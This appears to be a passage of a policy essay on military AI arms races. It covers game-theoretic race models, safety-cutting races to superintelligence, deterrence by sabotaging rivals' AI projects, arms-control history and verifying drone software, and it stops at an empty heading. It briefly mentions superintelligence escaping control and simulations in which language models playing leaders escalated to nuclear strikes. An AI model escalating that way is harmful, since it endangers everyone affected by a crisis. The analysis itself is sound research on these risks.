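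A cyber attack that blinded a country's warning sensors during a crisis could be dangerous even if it destroyed no weapons, because the country's leaders might conclude that missiles were on the way. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a 2019 argument by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States may need an automated response system using AI, because new weapons leave so little time to react. Very few scholars support automating nuclear use, and critics think it would make war more likely. Secure submarines also weaken the case for automation, since a state that is sure it can retaliate later has time to find out what happened.

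Nobody has publicly shown that AI can track an entire submarine fleet or blind a country's warning network. The evidence therefore still favours deterrence, but less firmly than the long nuclear peace might suggest, because a breakthrough in detection would probably be kept secret. Even without a breakthrough, leaders might wrongly believe that AI had exposed their submarines and feel the same pressure to strike first as leaders did in 1914.

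Jervis suggested that a state could reassure its rival by not threatening the rival's submarines. He doubted that many states would do so, because a government with no plans to attack tends to assume that others know this.

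## What kind of race rival states are in

Reassuring a rival can stop a race only if the rival would hold back once it felt safe. A state that wants to lead whatever others do would treat the reassurance as a chance to pull ahead. The case for building AI weapons assumes that a democracy's restraint would not change how fast or how carefully its rivals build them.

### Two games with different answers

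Suppose two states each choose between racing to build an AI weapon and holding back. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each state, from 4 for the best down, in two situations that game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

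In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. A state that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although they would score 3 each if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

In the stag hunt, each state would rather hold back, provided the other does too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the average payoffs are:

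Holding back: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when p is above 50%. Below that, two states that both want restraint will race out of mistrust.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a state would rather have nobody build the weapon or be the only one that has it. Karp said he would accept heavy legal limits if he knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build AI weapons. Those are stag hunt preferences, combined with a belief that rivals are very unlikely to hold back. The Pentagon's stated aim of dominance fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Inspections might be enough to end a race between two states with Karp's preferences, but states in a prisoner's dilemma would also need a penalty for racing.

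It is hard to tell from states' behaviour which game they are playing. Pearson argues in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that neither the United States nor China seems willing to give up a technological advantage for precaution, and points to their refusal to sign the declaration at the 2026 REAIM summit. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma would behave like this, but so would two states in a stag hunt if each saw a 30% chance that the other would hold back.

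Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint if they face each other repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races for good. A state that cheats by racing first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. If it can cheat undetected for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 71%, so quick detection makes restraint easier to sustain. The threat of retaliation fails if one round in the lead settles the contest permanently. People fear that the most powerful AI could provide such a lead, but this is much less plausible for drones.

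### Richardson's equations

States seldom choose between racing and stopping altogether. More often they decide how much to build. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered the forecasting of weather by calculation, described such build-ups with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The number k measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The last term, g, covers reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's current level, such as ambition or an old grievance.

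Arms stop growing when both rates of change are zero. If the two sides are alike, this happens when each side's arms equal g/(a − k). With a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10, that level is 20. If k rises to 0.9, it is 100. Once k reaches 1, there is no stable level, and both sides keep arming until something outside the equations stops them, such as bankruptcy or war.

One side could restrain itself by setting its g to zero, so that it arms only in response to the other. It could also go further and have no arms at all.

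| Policy of the restrained side | Final levels when k = 0.5 (restrained side, rival) | Final levels when k = 0.9 (restrained side, rival) |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 20 and 20 | 100 and 100 |
| Arms only in response | 6.7 and 13.3 | 47 and 53 |
| No arms at all | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |

When one state restrains itself, both states end up with lower levels of arms, but the restrained state falls behind. If the rivals react more strongly to each other, that restraint lowers both levels further. The relative gap between them is also smaller, provided the restrained state keeps responding to its rival.

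This makes it hard to believe both that the United States is in an arms race with China and that American restraint would achieve nothing. If the two countries are in a race, k is high, and American restraint should greatly reduce what China builds. If China would build the same weapons anyway, k is close to zero and there is no race. Karp's side can reply that the gap between the two arsenals matters more than their total size, since facing 10 weapons with none may be worse than facing 100 with 100. Richardson's equations can't settle this because they leave out war, and therefore any value in being ahead.

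They also assume that each side reacts mechanically and never plans ahead, whereas a real government might see a rival's restraint as its chance to win and arm faster. They assume that each side knows how many arms the other has, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. And they treat arms as a single quantity, although better software can make every drone an army already owns more dangerous.

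The equations also treat costs as fixed, but AI is getting cheaper, which would lower a, the burden of being armed. If a fell from 1 to 0.8 while k stayed at 0.5, each side would settle at 33 instead of 20, though neither had become more hostile or more sensitive to the other. So we can't conclude that rivals are driving each other on just because both arsenals are growing.

Researchers also disagree about whether arms races lead to war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews the evidence. Richardson and Wallace found that wars were more likely after rapid build-ups. A 1987 study found no such effect for short bursts of arming. A 1997 study found that most arms races made conflict more likely, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. Those exceptions might apply to the United States and China.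 States also arm because they expect a war, so even a strong correlation would not show that arming causes war.

### Racing at the cost of safety

The kind of arms build-up Richardson modelled has no finish line, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one of several competing teams builds the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
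2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for the losing teams.

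Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is:

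1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With full enmity and µ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, but only because the model assumes that full precautions always work.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 1:

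| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak can compete only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. On this account, sharing information about AI capabilities could increase the danger, though many supporters of confidence-building measures favour it.

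That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped it, because luck matters in research and the weaker team sometimes wins, and added a number for how decisive a lead is. When decisiveness is 1, a team that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and when it is 10, the same team wins 99% of the time. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each side know only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Rivals that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close.

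Scharre's view of AI therefore bears on whether openness would make the competition safer, as well as on what to call it. If armed forces adopt models so slowly that a few months' lead decides little, openness should make the competition safer. But if the first state to build a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) could dominate the rest for good, openness between close rivals could make the competition more dangerous.

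The atomic bomb shows the harm that ignorance of a rival's progress can do. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Until the first test, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although their calculations had made this look improbable. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

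### When the side that is behind takes more risks

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead examines when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the trailing state is close behind, it cuts corners for a chance to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

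This complicates Anthropic's argument that a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave room for caution. A long lead may be safe if the rival accepts that it can't win, but a short lead over a hostile and capable rival can be more dangerous than no lead. The Pentagon's research chief estimates that China is six months to a year behind. A state trying to pull far ahead might also go through a period with a short, dangerous lead and never get beyond it.

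People in a laboratory game behaved much as this model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's risk-taking encouraged the other's. A game can't reproduce the stakes of a real race or the committees that make a government's decisions, but it shows that competition can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid.

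Making a technology safer doesn't always make the race safer. Suppose a new weapon has a 10% chance of causing a disaster when a state deploys it, and two rivals both find that too dangerous. Engineers then cut the risk to 5%, and both deploy it. The chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to almost 10%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation and finds that it can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety work when rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. This is a reason to be cautious about Horowitz's proposal to share safety techniques with rivals. It isn't decisive, though, because many states are already deploying AI weapons, and making those weapons safer would reduce the risk of disaster.

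The leading state might do better to trade its technology than to give it away. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share some of its technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power while checking that they don't divert material to weapons. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because the laggard loses the help if it breaks its promise. When the rewards for being first are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges. American chip controls don't offer China any technology in return for such a promise.

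Leaders' beliefs about the danger also matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. If governments behave similarly, rivals might race because they underestimate a serious danger, when both would slow down if they knew how serious it was.

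All these models of safety assume that a disaster hurts the state that caused it. That is true of a superintelligence that escapes control, or an automated system that starts a nuclear war by mistake. But if a targeting system mistakes a foreign school for a naval base, the state that used it may still win the war. Governments therefore have less reason to be careful with ordinary battlefield AI than the models suggest.

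### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed in 2025 that rival states could deter each other from racing instead of relying on trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale AI. They argue that any state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore threaten to disrupt the project by secretly sabotaging the AI's training or, if necessary, destroying the data centre.

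Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they predict that countries will use cyberattacks or strikes on computing and energy infrastructure to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. MAIM is also a recommendation, since they think states are already approaching such a standoff but would have to work to keep it stable.

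The prisoner's dilemma shows how the threat of sabotage could work. In that game, racing alone was worth 4 and joint restraint was worth 3. If successful sabotage reduces the 4 to 1, racing alone is worth less on average than joint restraint when sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which two states can both hold back if they trust each other enough. Much therefore depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to attempt sabotage and succeed.

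Critics doubt that states could meet even the basic conditions for deterrence by sabotage. A state can only sabotage a project in time if it knows how far the project has progressed, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is to find out. Seismic sensors can detect an underground nuclear test from another continent, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or running office software.

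A deterrent also needs a line that everyone recognises. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond if someone crosses it among the usual requirements, and finds that the MAIM proposal as written does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that AI lacks the clear red line that helps nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a model may improve a little every month, with no obvious moment at which a rival should act.

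The threat may not be credible either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, particularly while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If so, the threat would be least credible early on, when sabotage is easy, and would become more credible as a war over it became more likely.

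Even an effective threat might not last. *Against racing to AGI* grants that mutual deterrence has one advantage, which is that it slows both sides down, whereas an ordinary race speeds them up. But better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage secretly or by cyberattack, leaving only the threat of a missile strike, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. For now, the advance in AI hacking probably makes cyber sabotage easier, though nobody has shown that such sabotage works against a closely watched government project.

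*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which examines the proposal for the research organisation RAND, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and a co-author in AI Frontiers, replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. That reply is convincing if a government has announced that it wants dominance, but much less so if the government says it is building a medical research model and its rival has to guess whether that is true before bombing the project.

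Two of these critics, Mueller and Mazarr, would rather reduce the penalty for coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, which would deter attacks without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If such measures raised the value of holding back alone in the stag hunt from 1 to 1.5, a state would need to be only 33% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 50%. Resilience seems better than sabotage because a state can build it without knowing what its rival is doing.

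Neither plan would do much about ordinary military AI, such as $70 vision modules for drones, because no state is likely to bomb a data centre to stop a neighbour from fitting them.

### Evidence that rivals react to each other

Action and reaction are easiest to see in war. In Ukraine, for example, jamming led engineers to build self-guiding and fibre-optic drones. Each side could see what the other was doing and the losses it caused. It is much harder to know what drives two rivals at peace.

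American officials often say they are responding to China. Mishra and colleagues describe the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use AI, robots, lasers and large numbers of uncrewed weapons to counter China's growing military presence in Asia. In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. Hicks said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

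These are mostly reactions to a rival's ships and missiles, not to its AI. Hicks's argument for Replicator would still hold if China stopped all work on military AI. Limits on autonomous weapons alone might therefore be harder to negotiate than they look, because the United States would want concessions on ships and missiles in return.

Officials' statements are also imperfect evidence of their motives, because mentioning China helps them get money from Congress. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. China is an obvious reason to want one, but armies everywhere have also learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that drones matter. The Pentagon would have reason to merge its scattered drone programmes even if it had no rival in Asia.

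China's public plans also refer to the United States, at least in general terms. Its 2019 defence white paper accuses the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and forms of organisation. The following year, according to Mishra and colleagues, China affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of its plan to modernise its forces by 2035. This is consistent with China reacting to American progress. However, governments write white papers partly for foreign readers, and a government that wanted to arm anyway would find it convenient to blame the United States.

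China published its national AI plan three months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017. Three months is very little time to write a national plan, so the plan was probably not a response to Maven. Both governments were probably responding to the same advances in AI. The timing of these first big steps does not show what kind of race the two countries are in.

Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Much of this later growth could also have a common cause, since many countries would have bought more AI simply because it had become more useful.

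The evidence that governments are racing to build superintelligence is weaker still. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that China is trying to build it first. A secret Chinese project is possible, but China's public behaviour gives little reason to assume one. The United States hasn't behaved consistently like a country in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

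### Public opinion and domestic causes

Fear of a rival can change what voters will accept. Horowitz tested this with Americans in two survey experiments, published in 2016 as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. Earlier polls had asked about autonomous weapons in isolation and found widespread opposition. Participants in the experiments were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to see the weapons used when that would protect American troops.

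The experiments show that a rival's weapons alone can increase support, because only the scenario differed between groups of respondents. They don't show that governments follow such opinions, or that people would answer the same way now that they have seen AI drones in use, and they don't measure Chinese public opinion. But a politician could increase support by pointing to a rival's weapons, whether real or exaggerated.

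This gives domestic groups a reason to talk about rivals. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of an AI race comes from the American technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

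The case for domestic causes is stronger for superintelligence, where China's intentions are doubtful, than for drones, where Chinese factories and Russian attacks are plain to see. American military AI most likely has a mix of causes. Officials worry about China's forces as a whole, the technology has become cheap and useful, and companies and members of Congress benefit when the government buys more of it.

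A deal with a rival can remove only some of these causes. If China agreed to limit its drones and let others verify the limits, the United States would have less reason to buy drones for a war over Taiwan. But it would still want the kinds that had worked in Ukraine, and Congress would still want to keep the factories open.

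## When limits on weapons have held

States have tried to limit new weapons many times since the nineteenth century, and the results don't fit well with the idea that restraint is futile unless every rival joins. That idea goes further than Karp, who said he would accept strict limits on AI weapons if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build them. In the 1930s every major naval power accepted rules on submarine attacks, but the rules collapsed soon after the Second World War began. The great powers almost never used poison gas against each other in that war, even though the United States and Japan had not ratified the ban on it.

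### Bombers and submarines

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years. They feared weapons that could fly over the front and bombard undefended towns. The ban had lapsed by 1907, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign its renewal. About a month into the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a history of limits on weapons since ancient times. Soon all sides were bombing each other's cities.

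The next attempt failed despite wider agreement, although the earlier case seems to support the rule that every rival must join. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all promised US President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended, and Poland could do little to retaliate. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, until several German bombers got lost one night in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. The limit allowed bombers but restricted their targets, and crews at the time could not aim well enough to respect it.

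The submarine rules had a similar flaw. Agreements in 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to provide for the crew's safety. Germany accepted them in 1936, and Hitler ordered his navy to obey them on the day Britain declared war. But a submarine had to surface to follow the rules, which made it easy to shoot or ram, and it had no room for a captured crew. Britain also armed its merchant ships, and any ship with a radio could report a submarine's position. Germany began to abandon the rules within weeks of the war's start. The United States dropped them within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

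Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines in the early 1920s, but France and others refused. Scharre and Lamberth think such a ban might have lasted longer than rules on how submarines could be used.

### Gas and germs

The governments at The Hague also banned gas in 1899, but only in projectiles. In April 1915 German troops carried 5,730 canisters of chlorine to the front near Ypres and opened them by hand. Germany argued that it had not broken the rule, which was technically correct. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead.

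The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, whatever the means of delivery. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. By the Second World War, the Americans, British, Germans and Soviets each had tens of thousands of tonnes of mustard gas but kept it in storage.

Scharre and Lamberth give several reasons why the limit on gas held. Armies had learned that gas would not win the war and that the enemy would answer in kind. "No gas" was also a simple rule that nobody was likely to break by accident. Governments could keep gas in central stores, whereas they had to leave many decisions about bombing to the crews. But Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Bashar al-Assad later used it against Syrians who could not retaliate.

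The enemy's ability to retaliate therefore protected people better than its signature on a treaty did. This supports part of Karp's argument, because restraint in that war depended on both sides having the weapon. But that restraint does not show that they had to keep the weapon forever. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned production and stockpiling as well as use, and by 2022 its members had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, with inspectors verifying the destruction.

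In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for a treaty. Biological weapons added little to the power of a country that had nuclear weapons, and a cheap way to kill many people would mainly have helped weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while building a large secret weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. The convention has no inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and outsiders could not establish what had happened for more than a decade.

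The American decision to give up biological weapons helped produce a treaty, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, America's main rival, from developing them. Even so, the United States still had its nuclear deterrent, and there is little sign that giving up biological weapons made it less safe from attack.

### Lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined. Many armed forces could build such a laser, but none has put one into service. Armed forces give up little under the ban, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The ban also defines the weapon by what it is designed to do rather than by its power, so technical progress has not made the ban obsolete.

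Landmines are more useful, and the treaty on them is under much more strain. After only 14 countries supported a ban at the CCW in 1995, campaigners and willing governments pursued one outside it, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. It forbids making, stockpiling, transferring or using antipersonnel mines. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states that have not joined, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Yet states have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since 1997, and 158 states had no stockpile left by 2016.

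Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members of the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five blamed the threat from Russia. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said, "The enemy that is fighting, unfortunately, is not bound by any conventions" (TRT World, *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*).

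Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine is still a member because a state cannot leave the treaty during a war. It has declared its obligations suspended, which campaigners call unlawful. It is using mines that it makes with 3D printers and drops from drones.

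The stigma against landmines has also weakened outside the treaty. The United States had restricted its use of mines without joining, but the Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

The five states kept the ban for years although Russia never joined, and left only after Russia invaded a neighbour. According to the Russian outlet RBC, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, objected that states undermine such treaties if they obey them in peacetime and drop them when danger comes. He is right that people need these rules most in war, but governments are also most tempted to break them then.

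The treaty still has 162 members because Lebanon has joined. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) show that about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. This is consistent with the ban protecting people where governments accept it, although peaceful countries may simply be more willing to sign.

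### What the lasting limits had in common

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit has the best chance when states find a weapon horrible and not very useful. They also think it helps if the limit is clear and forces can follow it in practice, if states can see whether their rivals comply, and if only a few states need to agree. They think it matters little whether the agreement is legally binding. The table applies these conditions to the six cases.

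| Limit | Usefulness in war | Clear line that forces could keep | States needed | Could rivals check? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | High, or so leaders believed | No | Few | Yes | No |
| Submarine rules | High | No | Few | Yes | No |
| Poison gas, from 1925 | Fairly low | Yes | Few | Use, but not stocks | Mostly, between states that could retaliate |
| Biological weapons | Low | Yes | Few at first | No | Mostly, with a huge Soviet violation |
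| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Several | Use, but not development | Yes |
| Landmines | Moderate | Yes | Many | Partly | Mostly, until members felt threatened |

A weapon's usefulness seems to matter most to whether limits on it hold. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them won't give them up. This argument runs some risk of being circular, because people may call a weapon useless partly because armies stopped using it. Gas did have some military value, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. A clear rule and the fear of retaliation were enough to outweigh that value.

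The ability to verify compliance matters less than one might expect. Limits on bombing cities and attacking ships failed even though rivals could easily see violations.

### Three possible limits on AI

| Condition | No AI authority over nuclear launch | No autonomous weapons aimed at people | No military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horrible and not very useful | Yes, for most nuclear states | Horrible, but increasingly useful | No |
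| Clear line | Fairly clear | Clear on paper | No |
| Few states needed | Yes, nine | No | No |
| Rivals can check | Hardly at all | Hardly at all before use, sometimes after | No |

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has the best prospects. The United States and China already endorsed human control of these weapons in a 2024 statement. Outsiders could not check whether a state kept its promise, but a state would gain little by breaking it unless it feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.

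Governments also have good reasons to want this limit for themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national leaders. The models sometimes escalated suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and a simulation differs from a real crisis, but a general would want much better results before trusting a language model with a launch.

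AI advice is the harder problem. Fujimoto and Benz note that an American plan to link all military command systems relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and that one of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. If a president receives a software warning that missiles will land in ten minutes, along with a recommended response, the president still makes the decision. The state has therefore kept the limit, but the recommendation may have determined what the president decides.

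The antipersonnel mine is the closest precedent for autonomous weapons aimed at people, and already counts as one under the ICRC's definition. The history of the mine ban suggests that many states would accept a wider ban and most would keep it, but some would leave if they expected infantry to cross their border. An AI drone that can hunt soldiers despite jamming may be more useful than a mine, which would make leaving more tempting.

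States would also have to decide what counts as aiming at people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to define AI-enabled weapons by how they behave, while the laser ban could be a precedent for defining them by their purpose. Either way, a drone built to find lorries will kill drivers. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly exempts anti-vehicle mines, including some with devices that can kill anyone who tampers with them. This exemption did not ruin the treaty, because the public could still understand "no antipersonnel mines".

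Bans are sometimes easier to agree on before armies depend on a weapon. Russia is already using drones that choose their own targets, so the chance to ban such weapons early may not last long.

A ban on all military AI meets none of the conditions. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to asking nineteenth-century states to fight without anything industry had produced. The ban would have to cover even software that predicts when a truck needs repair, which armies want and people don't find horrible. The claim that restraint is futile unless every rival joins is close to true for a ban this broad.

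### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors could measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack, because that may depend on a single setting.

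Inspectors could read a drone's software if the state let them. If 5% of a large fleet carried a banned program, inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that carried it. But they would find nothing if the state installed the program after they left. A state can update thousands of drones very quickly, whereas building more missiles takes months or years.

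*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* discusses some remedies. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, though a routine update just before a war might then look like cheating. Manufacturers could also store the permitted program on a chip that nobody can rewrite. That would prevent a quick update, but a mechanic could still replace the chip, and the owner would be unable to correct faults in the program. Neither method would reveal weapons that a state had never declared.

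States could instead limit things that are easier to observe.

States could limit the number of weapons platforms they have. The naval treaty of 1922 limited the size of fleets without any inspections, probably because nobody can hide the construction of a battleship. A state worried about swarms could likewise seek a ban on all small armed drones, whether or not they used AI. Satellites and spies would miss many of them, since a workshop can make small drones and a soldier can attach a grenade to a civilian one. The bigger obstacle is that a limit that is easier to check often requires states to give up more. In this case, armies would have to give up ordinary piloted drones as well, and Ukraine could hardly agree to that.

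Observers could learn how a weapon behaves by watching tests and exercises. States could agree, for example, on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, and each navy could watch for violations. Large trials of a drone swarm would be hard to hide from satellites. But observers would miss anything tested only in simulation, and good behaviour in peacetime would not prove that a weapon had no separate mode for war.

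Computing hardware is easiest to monitor while a company is training a large model. Monitors could miss an army that only runs a finished model, because that takes far less computing power, and they would miss the processors in its drones. Any threshold based on computing power would also go out of date. The computing power needed for a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. That is a roughly 4,000-fold reduction in nine years.

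Records of human decisions could show who approved a strike, when, and what they had seen. If each entry contained a digital fingerprint of the one before it, nobody could later delete an entry without leaving a trace. Such records would help a country's own courts and perhaps its allies. They would not cover weapons that their owner had never connected to the system, and they could not show whether the person who approved a target had thought about it. An army would also be reluctant to show a rival how it finds targets.

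These methods would work better together. A state that wanted to field 50,000 banned drones would need factories, spare parts, trained crews and exercises, and would have to keep them all secret. Hiding 50 drones would be much easier, but so few would matter less.

### Ferguson's objection

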